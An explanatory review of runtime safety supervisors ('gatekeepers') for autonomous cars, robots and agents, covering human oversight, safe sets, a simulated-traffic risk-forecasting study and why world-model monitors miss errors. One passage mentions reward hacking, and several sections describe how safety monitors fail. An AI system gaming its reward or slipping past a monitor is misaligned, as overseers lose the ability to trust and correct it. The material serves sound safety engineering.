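# Gatekeepers for autonomous systems: supervisors that forecast danger and take over control

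## What is a gatekeeper for an autonomous system?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions, such as a self-driving car, a drone or a software agent working through tasks on a computer. A gatekeeper is a second mechanism that watches such a system, estimates where its current behaviour is heading and decides who or what should be in control. It leaves the system alone most of the time, but when the forecast is bad enough, it passes control to a more careful program or person. A driving instructor with a second brake pedal does much the same for a learner. Engineers have built gatekeepers for aircraft, spacecraft, road vehicles and walking robots, under many names. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) calls the approach run time assurance, and *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2024) calls the mechanism a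 safety filter.

### The parts

Britain's Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency tests prospective driving instructors. Its guidance for examiners, *The instructional ability test (part 3)*, includes a model opening for a beginner's lesson in a car with dual controls. The instructor asks the pupil to drive as carefully as possible and explains that the instructor can take control in an emergency, but will do so only if the instructor feels the pupil is not dealing with the situation. If that happens, they will talk it over so that the pupil understands for next time.

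That short speech covers every part of a gatekeeper. A *policy* is a rule that maps what a driver or machine observes to what it does. The pupil's driving is the *nominal policy*, the one that runs when nobody intervenes. The instructor's attention to the road and the pupil is the *monitor*, which estimates future risk. The switching rule, which determines when the instructor takes over, is "not dealing with the situation". The instructor is also the *supervisor*, the person or system that may take over. The last part is a rule for giving control back. The agency wants instructors to find a safe place to stop after a dangerous moment, go through it with the pupil and agree what to do differently before carrying on.

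Designers must specify when a gatekeeper returns control, and Hobbs and colleagues describe two options. An unlatched gatekeeper returns control as soon as the danger signal clears, which is simple but can make control switch rapidly back and forth, wearing out parts and jolting passengers. A latched gatekeeper keeps control until some further condition is met, like a driving instructor who pulls over to talk before letting the student drive again. The condition may be that a fixed time has passed, the system has reached a particular position, or a human operator has looked into the problem and released the latch.

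The policy that takes over matters just as much. A *cautious policy* is slower or more conservative than the nominal one, but nobody has proved it safe. A *backup policy* is a fallback that designers have shown, under a stated model of the world, to bring the system to a safe condition and keep it there. For a car, that condition might be standing still in a safe spot. An aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air, so its backup might be a circle it can fly indefinitely without hitting anything. The nominal driver can also be a person. On F-16 fighter jets, a program takes over from the pilot when a crash into the ground is imminent.

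Examiners mark down an instructor who ignores a developing situation and leaves the pupil to struggle, and also one who takes control when the pupil is plainly coping. Engineers call the first error a missed detection and the second a false alarm, and which is worse depends on the job. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of lift doors, where failing to notice a person in the way is serious but a needless stop is tolerable because there are nearly always stairs.

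### Who supervises whom

Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI*, compare their gatekeeper to a driving instructor, but it is a program. It switches simulated highway cars between an aggressive and a defensive policy. No person takes part while the cars are moving. People decide beforehand how much speed, collisions and safe distances should count, and they choose the *risk threshold*, the level of forecast risk at which control switches.

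A gatekeeper is a program that switches another program between policies, and a person may do no more than set preferences and a threshold. The Simplex architecture, which pairs an unproven controller with a proven one, can run in the same way. Whether this still counts as human control depends partly on the definition. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue that control needs either a person judging in real time or limits defined in advance. Advance limits are routine where machinery runs too fast for people, as with automated fuel injector pumps. But they are enough on their own only if the designers have formalised all the relevant systems and every scenario in which the limits must apply. That is feasible for a fuel pump but much harder for a car in city traffic. Manheim and Homewood think that designing such limits becomes impossible if the context changes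 or the system's scope of action is open-ended.

In a different arrangement, the monitoring software calls a human supervisor, who does not have to watch all the time. Manheim and Homewood give the example of anomaly detection, where people get involved only after an alert. The Pentagon has a similar rule for autonomous weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a system that cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commanders intended must either break off or get further input from its operator before it continues. Unlike breaking off, getting input requires an operator who is reachable and has time to answer.

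Automated systems are often poor at assessing the limits of their own competence. Even one that registers high uncertainty may carry on if nobody has built in a mechanism for deferring to a person. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), an EU privacy watchdog, lists the common belief that any automated system will defer when it meets something strange among the flawed assumptions in its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The remedy is to specify what triggers a handover. A program that decides welfare claims, for instance, could alert an official whenever income records conflict with the income the applicant declared, and transfer the case when necessary.

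A gatekeeper can also be a person who watches the system and may override it, as the instructor does. The EDPS calls this human oversight, meaning that at least one operator monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. No software decides when to call the operator, so if the operator's attention drifts, the gatekeeper stops working even though the operator is still present.

A person *in the loop* approves each action before the system takes it. A person *on the loop* watches the system act and can step in to stop it. If the person does nothing, the system waits in the first case and goes ahead in the second.

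Official definitions of "in the loop" differ. The Congressional Research Service explains that, for the US military, a weapon has a human in the loop if it engages only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected. Some "fire and forget" missiles qualify, even though they steer themselves after launch. "On the loop" means that operators can monitor and halt an engagement, and "out of the loop" means that the weapon selects and engages targets without further intervention. The European Commission's 2019 civilian guidelines, as quoted in the law firm Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, define "in the loop" as "the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system", which is often impossible and not always desirable. Being able to intervene is weaker than having to approve, so a reader who sees the phrase in a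 regulation or a sales brochure should check which one it means.

Putting a person in the loop can be the stronger safeguard, but approval easily becomes a formality. Manheim and Homewood describe systems in which a person signs off a decision that the computer has in effect already made. The designers included the person to meet a requirement and never built the system to use that person's judgment. Even experts tend to defer to the machine. The EDPS cites an experiment, published in *Radiology* in 2023, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy dropped significantly, whatever their experience. The EDPS concludes that a human and a machine together are not automatically better than either alone, and that without deliberate design the combination may compound the weaknesses of both.

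### Why the monitor has to look ahead

Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. If the only rule is "do not hit the wall", the car has not yet broken it, even though it is certain to crash.

The example shows the difference between forbidden states and the safe set, which ordinary talk about safety conflates. *Forbidden states* are those the system must never enter, here any state in which the car has hit the wall. The *safe set* contains only the states from which the system can still avoid every forbidden state. In the remaining states, the car has not yet hit the wall but can no longer avoid hitting it.

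For a car driving straight at a wall, the boundary is easy to calculate. A car at speed *v* with maximum braking *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop. At distance *d* from the wall it is therefore in the safe set only if

*v*² ≤ 2*ad*.

If the brakes can slow the car at about 9.8 metres per second squared, which is good braking on a dry road, the car needs roughly 330 feet to stop from 100 miles per hour, but the wall is two feet away. At that distance, the highest safe speed is a little under 8 miles per hour. The formula also shows that the safe set depends on the car and its controls as well as the wall. A wet road might halve the braking, which would double the stopping distance. A gatekeeper whose only backup is braking must also classify some states as unsafe even though the car could escape them by swerving.

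A monitor that reacts only to a present violation acts too late, because the violation is the crash. Triggering the alarm at a fixed distance helps only at some speeds, since 100 feet is ample at 30 miles per hour but far too short at 100. The monitor has to detect that the system is approaching the edge of the safe set, which requires predicting the future. Hsu and colleagues' review covers two main ways to do this. Designers can compute the boundary beforehand, as in the formula above, so that the running system only has to check which side it is on. Or the monitor can simulate what comes next while the system runs. Each simulated run is a *rollout*, and how far it extends into the future is the *forecast horizon*. Precomputing the boundary becomes intractable for complicated systems. Simulation works better for those, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that its predictions become more sensitive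 to noise as the simulated path gets longer.

Gatekeepers also differ in which future they simulate. Walters and colleagues' program estimates how much trouble the cars will run into if they keep following their current policies. Many designs meant to guarantee safety simulate the backup policy instead, checking, for example, whether braking would still work if it began a moment from now. A car can be heading for trouble and still have plenty of room to stop, so the two checks may trigger a switch at quite different times.

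A warning that comes early enough for a program may be too late for a human supervisor in the same car. The program can apply the brakes almost at once, but a person who has been looking elsewhere takes longer to react, and at 100 miles per hour the car travels another 147 feet with every second of delay.

### Safer than what?

To show that a gatekeeper makes a system safer, an evaluation needs two comparisons. Comparing it with the nominal policy running alone shows whether the gatekeeper prevented anything. People are more likely to omit the second comparison, with a policy that is always cautious, but it is more revealing. A gatekeeper that makes a reckless car drive gently for a third of its journey will probably reduce crashes even if it picks the moments at random, so having fewer crashes than the reckless car is weak evidence that the forecasts are any good.

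A system that is always cautious is hard to beat on safety, but it is not very useful. Hsu and colleagues point out that where nothing else moves, a robot can avoid all collisions by staying still. They also recall early self-driving prototypes that took the off-ramp after failing to merge onto a moderately busy highway. A comparison with constant caution therefore has to measure how much of its task the system completes as well as how often it collides.

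Walters and colleagues ran two baselines in simulated traffic. In one, all the cars under study drove aggressively throughout, and in the other they all drove defensively. They expected the defensive cars to crash least. A realistic goal for a gatekeeper is to crash almost as rarely as the defensive cars while keeping most of the aggressive cars' speed. A result halfway between the baselines on both crashes and speed would not be much of an achievement, because a moderately careful driver who never switches styles might do as well.

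## How does a forecasting gatekeeper work, and did it make simulated traffic safer?

Walters and colleagues came close to that goal for about half of each simulated run. When all twelve of the cars under study had a gatekeeper, they crashed about as rarely as cars that always drove defensively, and they drove nearly as fast as cars that always drove aggressively. Later in the run, they crashed more often than the defensive cars. When only four of the twelve had a gatekeeper, the improvement was slight.

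The experiment is simple enough to follow from people's preferences to the switch in control, but it lacks some comparisons that would show whether the forecasts caused any improvement in safety.

### From preferences to a risk score

The calculation starts with a *loss*, a number for how badly things are going for one car at one moment. Walters and colleagues built it from speed, collisions and defensive driving. A car scores best on speed when it travels at a target speed, and worse when it goes slower or faster. A collision brings a large fixed penalty. The score for defensive driving starts at a maximum, and each nearby car lowers it by an amount proportional to

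(*w*² + *c*) / (2ᵐ*d*).

Here *d* is the distance between the two cars, *m* is the number of lanes separating them, *w* is their closing speed and *c* is a constant penalty for being near at all. If the cars are drifting apart, *w* is zero. Doubling the closing speed quadruples the *w*² part, much as braking distance grows with speed, and each lane between the cars halves the penalty. The loss is the sum of the three scores with the sign reversed, so a higher number is worse. The researchers chose the target speed, the crash penalty and several other constants by rule of thumb.

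Next comes a *preference distribution*, which assigns every possible loss *L* a number for how desirable people find it:

*p*(*L*) = exp(−*βL*) / *Z*.

*Z* makes the numbers add up to one, and *β* determines how steeply desirability drops as the loss grows. To set *β*, people only have to say how many times more desirable the best outcome is than the worst. Suppose they consider a loss of 0 a hundred times as desirable as a loss of 1. Then *β* is the natural logarithm of 100, or about 4.6, and a loss of 0.5 is ten times as desirable as a loss of 1.

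The cost of an outcome is the negative logarithm of its desirability, which undoes the exponential:

−ln *p*(*L*) = *βL* + ln *Z*.

Since the monitor cannot know which outcome will occur, it averages the cost over many rollouts. Writing E[*L*] for the average loss at a simulated step, the expected cost of that step is

*G* = *β*E[*L*] + ln *Z*.

Finally, the monitor adds up the expected costs over a forecast horizon of *n* steps, giving later steps less weight:

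Cumulative Risk Exposure = *G*₀ + *γG*₁ + *γ*²*G*₂ + … + *γ*ⁿ*G*ₙ.

The discount factor *γ* is normally a little below 1. If it were 0.9, a cost ten steps ahead would count about a third as much as an immediate one.

For the traffic experiment, Walters and colleagues simplified this to the discounted sum of expected losses, without *β* or ln *Z*. This does not change which of two futures looks worse, because *β* only stretches the scale and ln *Z* only shifts it. But it changes the units, so a threshold that suits one version would be wrong for the other.

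The result is an average, so a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing 100 counts the same as a certain loss of 1. Preference distributions can express an aversion to risk, as Walters and colleagues point out, but the exponential form adds none because the logarithm cancels the exponential. A designer who wants the gatekeeper to give extra weight to rare, terrible outcomes has to build that weight into the loss itself.

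Including speed in the loss also means that a car stuck behind a slow lorry has a higher "risk" even if it is perfectly safe, because it is missing its target speed. In principle, the gatekeeper could respond to a traffic jam by making the car drive more cautiously, which would not help it reach that speed. *Risk-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Overtaking* (2026) avoids this by separating the reward for efficiency and comfort from the cost for collisions and leaving the lane. The driving policy must maximise the reward while keeping the expected cost within a fixed limit, so driving faster cannot compensate for exceeding that limit.

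Adding up losses over time can also hide a brief danger among several calm moments. In *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026), the gatekeeper uses the highest risk anywhere along the planned path instead of the total. When that peak passes a threshold, the gatekeeper switches from a neural network's plan to a second planner. Using the peak makes a short, severe danger harder to miss but also makes the system more sensitive to a single bad estimate.

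### Should uncertainty count for or against a policy?

The full version of Cumulative Risk Exposure has one more term, which comes from *active inference*, a theory in neuroscience about how brains perceive and act. According to the theory, an agent chooses between policies by comparing their *expected free energy*. This combines the cost of the likely outcomes with the information the agent expects to gain, meaning how far new observations would shift its beliefs. Walters and colleagues allow the information term to have either sign. Leaving out the constant and writing *I* for the information gain, the cost of a step is either

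*G* = *β*E[*L*] − *I* or *G* = *β*E[*L*] + *I*.

Suppose a car can stay in its lane or turn onto an unfamiliar road, and the monitor assigns both choices an expected cost of 1.0. The car would learn more by turning, with an information gain of 0.5, than by staying, with a gain of 0.1. (All these numbers are invented.) Lower scores are better. With the minus sign, staying scores 0.9 and turning scores 0.5, so turning looks better. With the plus sign, the scores are 1.1 and 1.5, so the car should stay in its lane.

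Walters and colleagues suggest the minus sign for fields that involve exploration, such as research and corporate strategy. They recommend the plus sign where safety is critical and surprises are unwelcome. A gatekeeper that wrongly used the minus sign would give a manoeuvre a lower risk score because its outcome was hard to foresee.

The usual formula in active inference has the minus sign, which encourages exploration. In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) argue that this urge to explore does not follow from the theory, though the theory's supporters often say it does. They extended the quantity that the theory uses for present observations into the future, in what they consider the most natural way, and got a formula that discourages exploration. So a designer has to choose the sign to suit the job rather than derive it from the theory.

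In the traffic experiment, the researchers used neither sign and dropped the uncertainty term, because their monitor could observe the whole state of the simulated road and they assumed that their loss and preferences were correct. They acknowledge that what remains is identical to expected utility with a time discount, a standard tool of decision theory. In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, De Vries, Nuijten and colleagues (2025) describe a similar reduction for active inference in general, where planning without the information-seeking terms becomes a risk-based optimisation of utility.

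The crash figures are therefore evidence about forecasts of average loss, not about the full free-energy measure. Walters and colleagues expect the full measure to be useful in later experiments where the monitor detects only part of the road.

### One decision, step by step

Every five simulation steps, each gatekeeper simulates the next ten steps 128 times, starting from the current traffic. It adds up the discounted loss for its own car in each run, and the average over the 128 runs is that car's risk. Gatekeepers on neighbouring cars then share their results, and each replaces its own figure with the average for its neighbourhood.

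Every car with a gatekeeper starts in the aggressive policy, which Walters and colleagues call Hotshot. The gatekeeper switches the car to the Defensive policy when the pooled risk rises above 2.2, and back to Hotshot when it falls below 1.8 (1.1 and 0.9 times a threshold of 2). The gap between these values is an example of *hysteresis*, and it keeps the car from switching rapidly back and forth. Each switch takes ten steps, as the settings for following distance and lane changes gradually shift to those of the new policy.

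Take three neighbouring cars, A, B and C, all with gatekeepers. The risk values in this example are invented. At step 40, 112 of car A's rollouts contain no collision and have an average total loss of 2.0. The other 16 contain a collision and average 6.0. Car A's own risk is then

(112 × 2.0 + 16 × 6.0) / 128 = 2.5.

The next three decisions for car A might go like this:

| Step | Risk of A | Risk of B | Risk of C | Average | What A's gatekeeper does |
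|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.3 | Starts the switch to Defensive |
| 45 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | Continues the switch |
| 50 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.7 | Starts the switch back to Hotshot |

The average of 2.0 at step 45 falls between the level that triggers caution and the lower level that ends it. By step 50 the car has only just become fully Defensive, and the gatekeeper is already changing it back.

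The gradual switch makes driving smoother, but it takes as long as the entire forecast. If the collision the monitor predicted at step 40 is five steps away, car A will be only halfway to Defensive when it reaches that point.

Pooling also means that a car in serious danger may get no help if its neighbours are safe. If B and C had scored 1.7 and 1.8 at step 40, the average would have been 2.0 and car A would have stayed in Hotshot, even though it crashed in one of every eight rollouts. Pooling can also make a car drive defensively when only its neighbours are in danger. This is deliberate, because Walters and colleagues want gatekeepers to keep a car from speeding up when doing so would benefit that car but make things worse for the group.

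The low reading at step 50 also does not show that car A can safely return to Hotshot. The rollouts follow the car's current policy, so they forecast what will happen if it keeps driving defensively. The gatekeeper checks whether the return is safe five steps later, when it runs its next forecast.

### The traffic experiment

Walters and colleagues simulated 24 cars on a simple highway. Twelve were background traffic, set to change lanes readily to make driving harder. The other twelve were the cars being studied. Hotshot and Defensive are two settings of the same fixed driving rules, which don't use machine learning. Hotshot cars make aggressive lane changes more readily than Defensive cars, and they tailgate more readily when that helps them reach their target speed or lane.

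Walters and colleagues tested four arrangements of twelve cars: all in Hotshot and all in Defensive as baselines, four with gatekeepers and eight in Hotshot, and all twelve with gatekeepers. They ran each arrangement 1,200 times, for up to 80 steps per run. They wanted crashes to be common enough to compare, and they succeeded, as the scale on their plot of runs with a crash goes up to 750.

Among the baselines, the Hotshot cars were consistently better on speed and worse on defensive driving. They also had substantially more collisions and a higher average loss.

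With gatekeepers on all twelve cars, the cars matched the Hotshots on speed in the first half of the run and came close to the Defensive cars on the defensive-driving score. Around step 25, their loss was substantially lower than in either baseline. The number of runs with a crash stayed level with the Defensive baseline, although for most of the run only about 10 to 40 per cent of the cars were in Defensive mode at any one time.

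In the second half of the run, the gatekept cars crashed more than the Defensive baseline. This part should have been easier, because traffic was settling down as the cars under study, which had a higher target speed, had already passed many of the others. Walters and colleagues do not establish why the gatekept cars did worse. One possible reason is that most of them were still driving as Hotshots.

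With only four gatekeepers, crashes were "slightly but measurably" rarer than in the Hotshot baseline.

These differences are hard to quantify because the results are published as curves with 90 per cent confidence bands, without a table of final crash counts. The second half of the curves is especially hard to interpret because some runs had already ended. A run stopped early if one of four tracked cars crashed or if six or more vehicles were in a collision at once. The researchers do not explain how they handled these runs when averaging speed and loss. If they left them out, the later averages describe only the runs that had avoided such crashes.

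Walters and colleagues conclude that gatekeepers ultimately achieved lower loss than either baseline. That fits the dip around step 25, but loss also includes speed. A group of cars can crash more often than the Defensive baseline and still have a lower loss if it drives close enough to its target speed. The crash curve is a better measure of safety, and there full gatekeeping at best matched the Defensive baseline.

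### Did the forecasts make the difference?

Even badly timed caution would probably have prevented some crashes. To find out how many, the researchers could have run cars that switched to Defensive at random moments for the same share of the time, or cars that stayed at a fixed setting between Hotshot and Defensive. The study included neither control, though the second would have been easy because every gradual switch already takes a car through those intermediate settings.

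There is still some reason to think the forecasts helped. If crashes fell in proportion to the share of Defensive cars, having 10 to 40 per cent of cars in that mode should have closed only 10 to 40 per cent of the gap between the baselines. In the first half of the run, the gatekeeper closed nearly all of it. But the effect may not be proportional, because a few careful cars might break up a tightly packed group and prevent a pile-up wherever they are. Cars made Defensive at random would then also prevent more crashes than their share suggests. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a control that assigns Defensive mode at random.

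The monitor also made its forecasts with the same simulator that served as the world, so its world model was correct by construction, and it could observe everything relevant about the cars around it. The experiment therefore shows how useful such forecasts are when the model is right. No real car has these advantages, so real forecasts will be worse. A smaller problem is that the driving rules are deterministic, and Walters and colleagues do not explain why the 128 rollouts differ, so it is difficult to judge what kind of uncertainty their average covers.

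The researchers picked the threshold of 2 by hand. Losses in their plots are mostly between 0.125 and 0.2 per step, so if later steps are barely discounted, a total of 2 over ten steps means an average loss near the top of that range. A threshold of 2 also falls within the scale for average risk, which runs from 1.5 to 2.25, and produces a moderate amount of switching. A threshold of 1 would probably have kept nearly every car in Defensive mode, and a threshold of 4 might hardly ever have triggered a switch. The study gives results for only one threshold, so it does not show how quickly the benefit disappears with a worse choice.

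*Hierarchical Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2026) tested a driving planner in a single lane-change scenario with different limits on acceptable risk. Stricter limits made the car commit to its manoeuvre earlier. Testing the traffic gatekeeper at a range of settings would similarly give a curve of crashes against speed. If cars with fixed middle settings fell on the same curve, the forecasts would be adding nothing.

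Walters and colleagues say that users can reduce collisions simply by changing the stated preferences or raising the crash penalty. With the threshold unchanged, a higher penalty would make the gatekeeper switch to defensive driving more readily. But cars that drove defensively the whole time also crashed, so getting well below their crash rate would probably require a better policy to switch to.

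The scheme is also meant to make *reward hacking* harder, which is when a system learns to score well on a measure without doing what people wanted. It tries to do this by giving the stakeholders' true preferences only to the gatekeeper and hiding them from the system it supervises. The idea is sensible, but the simulation didn't test it, because the cars followed fixed rules and learned nothing.

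### Cars without a gatekeeper

In their abstract, Walters and colleagues say that gatekeepers can produce "significant positive externalities" for safety even when few cars have them. Externalities here are effects on people in cars without a gatekeeper. If the claim is right, it matters a great deal for policy, because the first buyers would be protecting everyone else on the road.

The reported measures do not show this. Speed, loss and defensive driving are averaged over the twelve cars under study, and the crash count is the number of runs in which one of those cars crashed. There are no separate figures for the eight Hotshot cars that shared the road with four gatekept ones, or for the twelve background cars.

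Total crashes can fall even if only the gatekept cars become safer. Suppose all twelve cars are equally likely to crash, and a gatekeeper halves the crashes of any car that has one. With four gatekeepers, total crashes fall by a sixth even if the other eight cars crash as often as before. Walters and colleagues found a slight improvement with four gatekeepers, so fewer crashes among the gatekept cars could account for all of it.

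Other cars plausibly benefit too, because a car that keeps its distance and avoids cutting in gives the drivers around it more time to react. But it may also frustrate an aggressive driver behind it into a risky lane change, and the background cars in this simulation changed lanes readily. This could be tested by comparing crashes among the eight Hotshot cars when the other four have gatekeepers with crashes among the same eight when every car is a Hotshot. The code is public, so this would not be a large project.

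In *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), 63 people drove in a simulator among different proportions of automated trucks. Excluding the last 300 metres before each merge, the researchers counted 113 near or actual rear-end collisions in 241 drives. They found no sign that the rate depended on the share of automated trucks. With so few events, the study could have missed a modest effect, and its trucks did not have gatekeepers of the kind Walters and colleagues built.

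*An Empirical Analysis of Cooperative Perception for Occlusion Risk Mitigation* (2026) is about simulated cars that share what their sensors detect, so that a car can learn of a hazard hidden from its own view. When only equipped cars could exchange information, safety improved little until a large share of the traffic had the equipment. When unequipped cars could also receive warnings, equipping 25 per cent of cars improved safety more than equipping 75 to 90 per cent had without those warnings.

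Cars without gatekeepers had no such link in the traffic experiment. The pooled risk is an average over neighbouring gatekeepers, so with four gatekeepers it covers at most four cars. A Hotshot car without a gatekeeper affects the calculation only as an obstacle, through its effect on the losses of nearby gatekept cars. If a gatekept car cut in front of it and left it with nowhere to go, the calculation would not directly include the danger to the Hotshot car's passengers.

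A car can estimate the risk it poses to others without their cooperation. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) built a planner that does this using only the information available to the automated car. They define risk as the expected severity of a collision and calculate it separately for each party, because the two sides can face different dangers. For example, a collision can hurt a cyclist far more than the people in the car. A driver may also have no idea what a car in the blind spot is about to do, even though that car can see the driver clearly.

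They ran the planner with three objectives. The egoistic version minimised the automated car's own risk, the altruistic version minimised the risk to everyone else, and the collective version minimised the average of the two. All three also tried to keep the car moving along its route. At one T-junction, the egoistic car turned left ahead of the approaching traffic, while the collective car stopped to let another vehicle pass.

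Over 683 scenarios, the collective planner exposed its own car to 7.5 to 8.7 per cent more risk than the egoistic planner did, but reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. The altruistic planner had the worst overall results, because it put its own car in considerably more danger without consistently making the others much safer than the collective planner did. The size of the benefit depended on how predictable the car was to others. Tolksdorf and colleagues had to set this predictability by hand at low, moderate or high, because models of what other drivers expect are still at an early stage.

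A gatekeeper could use the same method by estimating the risk to every nearby road user, including those without a gatekeeper, and counting it in the number it compares with its threshold. The system would then at least try to protect outsiders, but that would not prove that they benefit. The percentages from Tolksdorf and colleagues do not prove it either, because they measure changes in estimated risk, which the planner was minimising, and not changes in crashes. The other road users in the simulations also kept to their recorded or scripted paths whatever the automated car did. Real drivers would brake or swerve, which might prevent a collision or cause one further back.

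## How far can a forecast from simulation be trusted?

Even a perfect simulator gives a poor forecast if the monitor runs too few rollouts or ends them too early. The highway gatekeepers were limited in both ways, although their simulator matched the world exactly. On a real machine, the world model is also wrong in places, and it is often unclear where.

### Too few rollouts

Suppose a car has a 1 per cent chance of crashing within the forecast horizon. Each rollout then has a 99 per cent chance of containing no crash, and the chance that 128 independent rollouts all miss it is

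0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 0.28.

In more than a quarter of such forecasts, the danger does not appear at all. When it does appear, the estimate is rough. If a monitor estimates a probability *p* by counting crashes in *n* rollouts, the standard error, or typical size of the sampling error, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

If the probability of a crash is 1 per cent, an estimate from 128 rollouts has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, nearly as large as the probability itself. A monitor that finds no crash in 128 rollouts can exclude, with 95 per cent confidence, only crash probabilities above about 2.3 per cent. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the probability would take about 9,900 rollouts for a crash probability of 1 per cent, and about a million for one in 10,000.

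Walters and colleagues compared an average loss with a threshold. Running 128 rollouts is enough to estimate that average roughly, but a rare crash barely changes it. If a crash adds 4 to a rollout's total loss, a 1 per cent chance of one adds 0.04 to the average, which is a tenth of the gap between the level that triggers caution and the level that ends it. More rollouts would measure this increase more precisely, but an increase that small would still hardly ever cause a switch.

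*Importance sampling* makes estimates more precise with the same number of rollouts by simulating dangerous events more often than they really occur and then correcting for the difference. Suppose the car crashes only if the driver ahead brakes hard, which has a 1 per cent chance of happening. The monitor can make that driver brake hard in half the rollouts and count each crash as 0.01/0.5, or one-fiftieth of a crash. With 128 rollouts, the standard error falls from 0.9 to 0.09 percentage points, a reduction that would otherwise take a hundred times as many rollouts. This works only if the designers know which events lead to crashes and how likely those events are. It also leaves fewer rollouts for dangers nobody thought of, such as a cyclist coming out of a side street, so the estimates for those get worse.

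A monitor can also measure how close each rollout comes to a crash. The loss in the highway study penalises short distances and high closing speeds, so even a rollout without a crash adds information. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, Younger (2026) trained a network to predict the distance to the nearest hazard instead of a yes-or-no safety label. Distance changes gradually, so a planner can tell which small adjustments would make a plan safer. The method needs sensors that measure that distance, and near misses are informative only if they correlate with crashes. Cars in a slow queue are close together but rarely crash, while a child who runs out from behind a van may be hit without any near miss beforehand.

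Hsu and colleagues point out that a system can fail systematically in some unusual condition and still count as statistically safe, because the condition hardly ever occurs. Estimating the average crash rate more accurately does not reveal such failures. To find them, designers have to simulate the condition on purpose and report its crash rate separately.

### How far ahead to look

A forecast contains no information about what happens after it ends, so the horizon has to be long enough for a warning to be of use. A car with maximum braking *a* that keeps going at speed *v* covers its stopping distance, *v*²/2*a*, in

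*v*/2*a*

seconds. A monitor that simulates the current policy therefore has to look at least that far ahead if braking is the only way out. At 100 miles per hour on a dry road, that is 2.3 seconds. A one-second forecast would first contain the crash when the wall was 147 feet away, less than half the distance the car needs. The monitor also needs extra time for its own computation and for the interval between forecasts.

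Looking further ahead makes the forecast less accurate. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) explains that a world model uses its own prediction for one step as the starting point for the next, so small errors compound. Suppose each step adds a new error *e* and multiplies the existing error by *L*. After *n* steps, the total is

*e*(1 + *L* + *L*² + … + *L*ⁿ⁻¹).

If *L* is 1.1, the total is about 16*e* after ten steps and more than 1,100*e* after fifty. If *L* is 0.9, the total never exceeds 10*e*. A forecast therefore remains useful further ahead when small differences die out than when they grow.

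*SmallWorlds* (2025) tested four world models. One of them, MoSim, was fairly accurate over short periods, but its error grew exponentially with the length of the forecast. Error grew less in the other three. In a task with a spinning object, the error fell later on, probably because the object came to rest and became easy to predict.

Longer horizons also take more computing time. Younger's planner controlled a simulated robot that had to reach a series of goals without touching hazards. Choosing one move took 0.4 to 0.7 seconds with a horizon of 10 steps, and 2.2 to 3.6 seconds with 20 or 30. Violations were rarer at the longer horizons, but Younger had trained a separate world model for each horizon, so the difference may come from the models. A monitor that only checks a proposed plan needs less computation than a planner that searches for one.

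If a car needs a longer forecast than its world model can support, simulating more steps will not help. The car can instead slow down, since halving its speed halves the length of the shortest forecast it needs.

### When the world model is wrong

On a real road, a monitor has to predict whether a driver in the next lane will make room or close the gap, and the driver's choice may depend on what the autonomous car does. Hsu and colleagues describe two ways of representing this uncertainty. Designers can assign probabilities to the driver's possible behaviours, in which case the forecast is only as accurate as those probabilities. Or they can set limits on the driver's behaviour and require the system to stay safe whatever the driver does within those limits. If the limits include every physically possible swerve, the car can hardly ever overtake.

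World models also leave out parts of the physical world. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists friction, motor limits, communication delays and worn hardware among the things a learned model may omit, so a movement that looks safe in simulation may fail on the real machine. Planning can make the problem worse. When a planner searches a flawed model for the best plan, it may pick one that scores well only because the model is wrong.

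A common safeguard is to train several predictors and treat disagreement between them as a warning. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested this on the type of world model used by Dreamer, a learning system that predicts in a compressed code instead of full images. They used the model to predict 50 steps ahead on four simulated movement tasks, then ran the same actions in the simulator and compared the body positions.

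The prediction errors grew, but disagreement among the five predictors did not grow with them. It stayed low in rollouts from familiar starting points. In rollouts from unfamiliar ones, it began high but soon fell to the same level, even though the predictions were still wrong. Plots suggest this happened because the rollouts drifted towards situations that were common in the training data, where the predictors agreed. The model also predicted more reward than the actions earned. A gatekeeper that relied on disagreement could therefore treat the forecast as most reliable late in a rollout, when it was least accurate.

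Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, found a similar failure in a gatekeeper. They trained a world model on 1,500 drives by a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The predictors' disagreement hardly changed when the car entered the zone, and the gatekeeper that relied on this disagreement let the car crash.

Their alternative measures how wrong the last prediction turned out to be. Let *ẑ* be the state the model predicted and *z* the state it infers once the next observation arrives. The error is the distance between them, ‖*z* − *ẑ*‖. Recent errors determine a radius *q*, and the gatekeeper judges the next action by the least safe state within that radius of the new prediction:

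*V̄*(*ẑ*) = min *V*(*z*), over all *z* with ‖*z* − *ẑ*‖ ≤ *q*.

Here *V* is a learned safety score, and higher is safer. If the minimum score is too low, a safety policy takes over. In the slippery zone, the error rose sharply, the radius grew and the car steered away in time.

Cao and Bansal also ran 480 trials on a real robot arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. In one condition, the world model received observations ten control steps old, a delay of two-thirds of a second. With this delay, the best of the older methods rescued only half as many of the throws that would otherwise have missed. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) recommends checking how old the observations are before relying on a forecast, which would address this fault.
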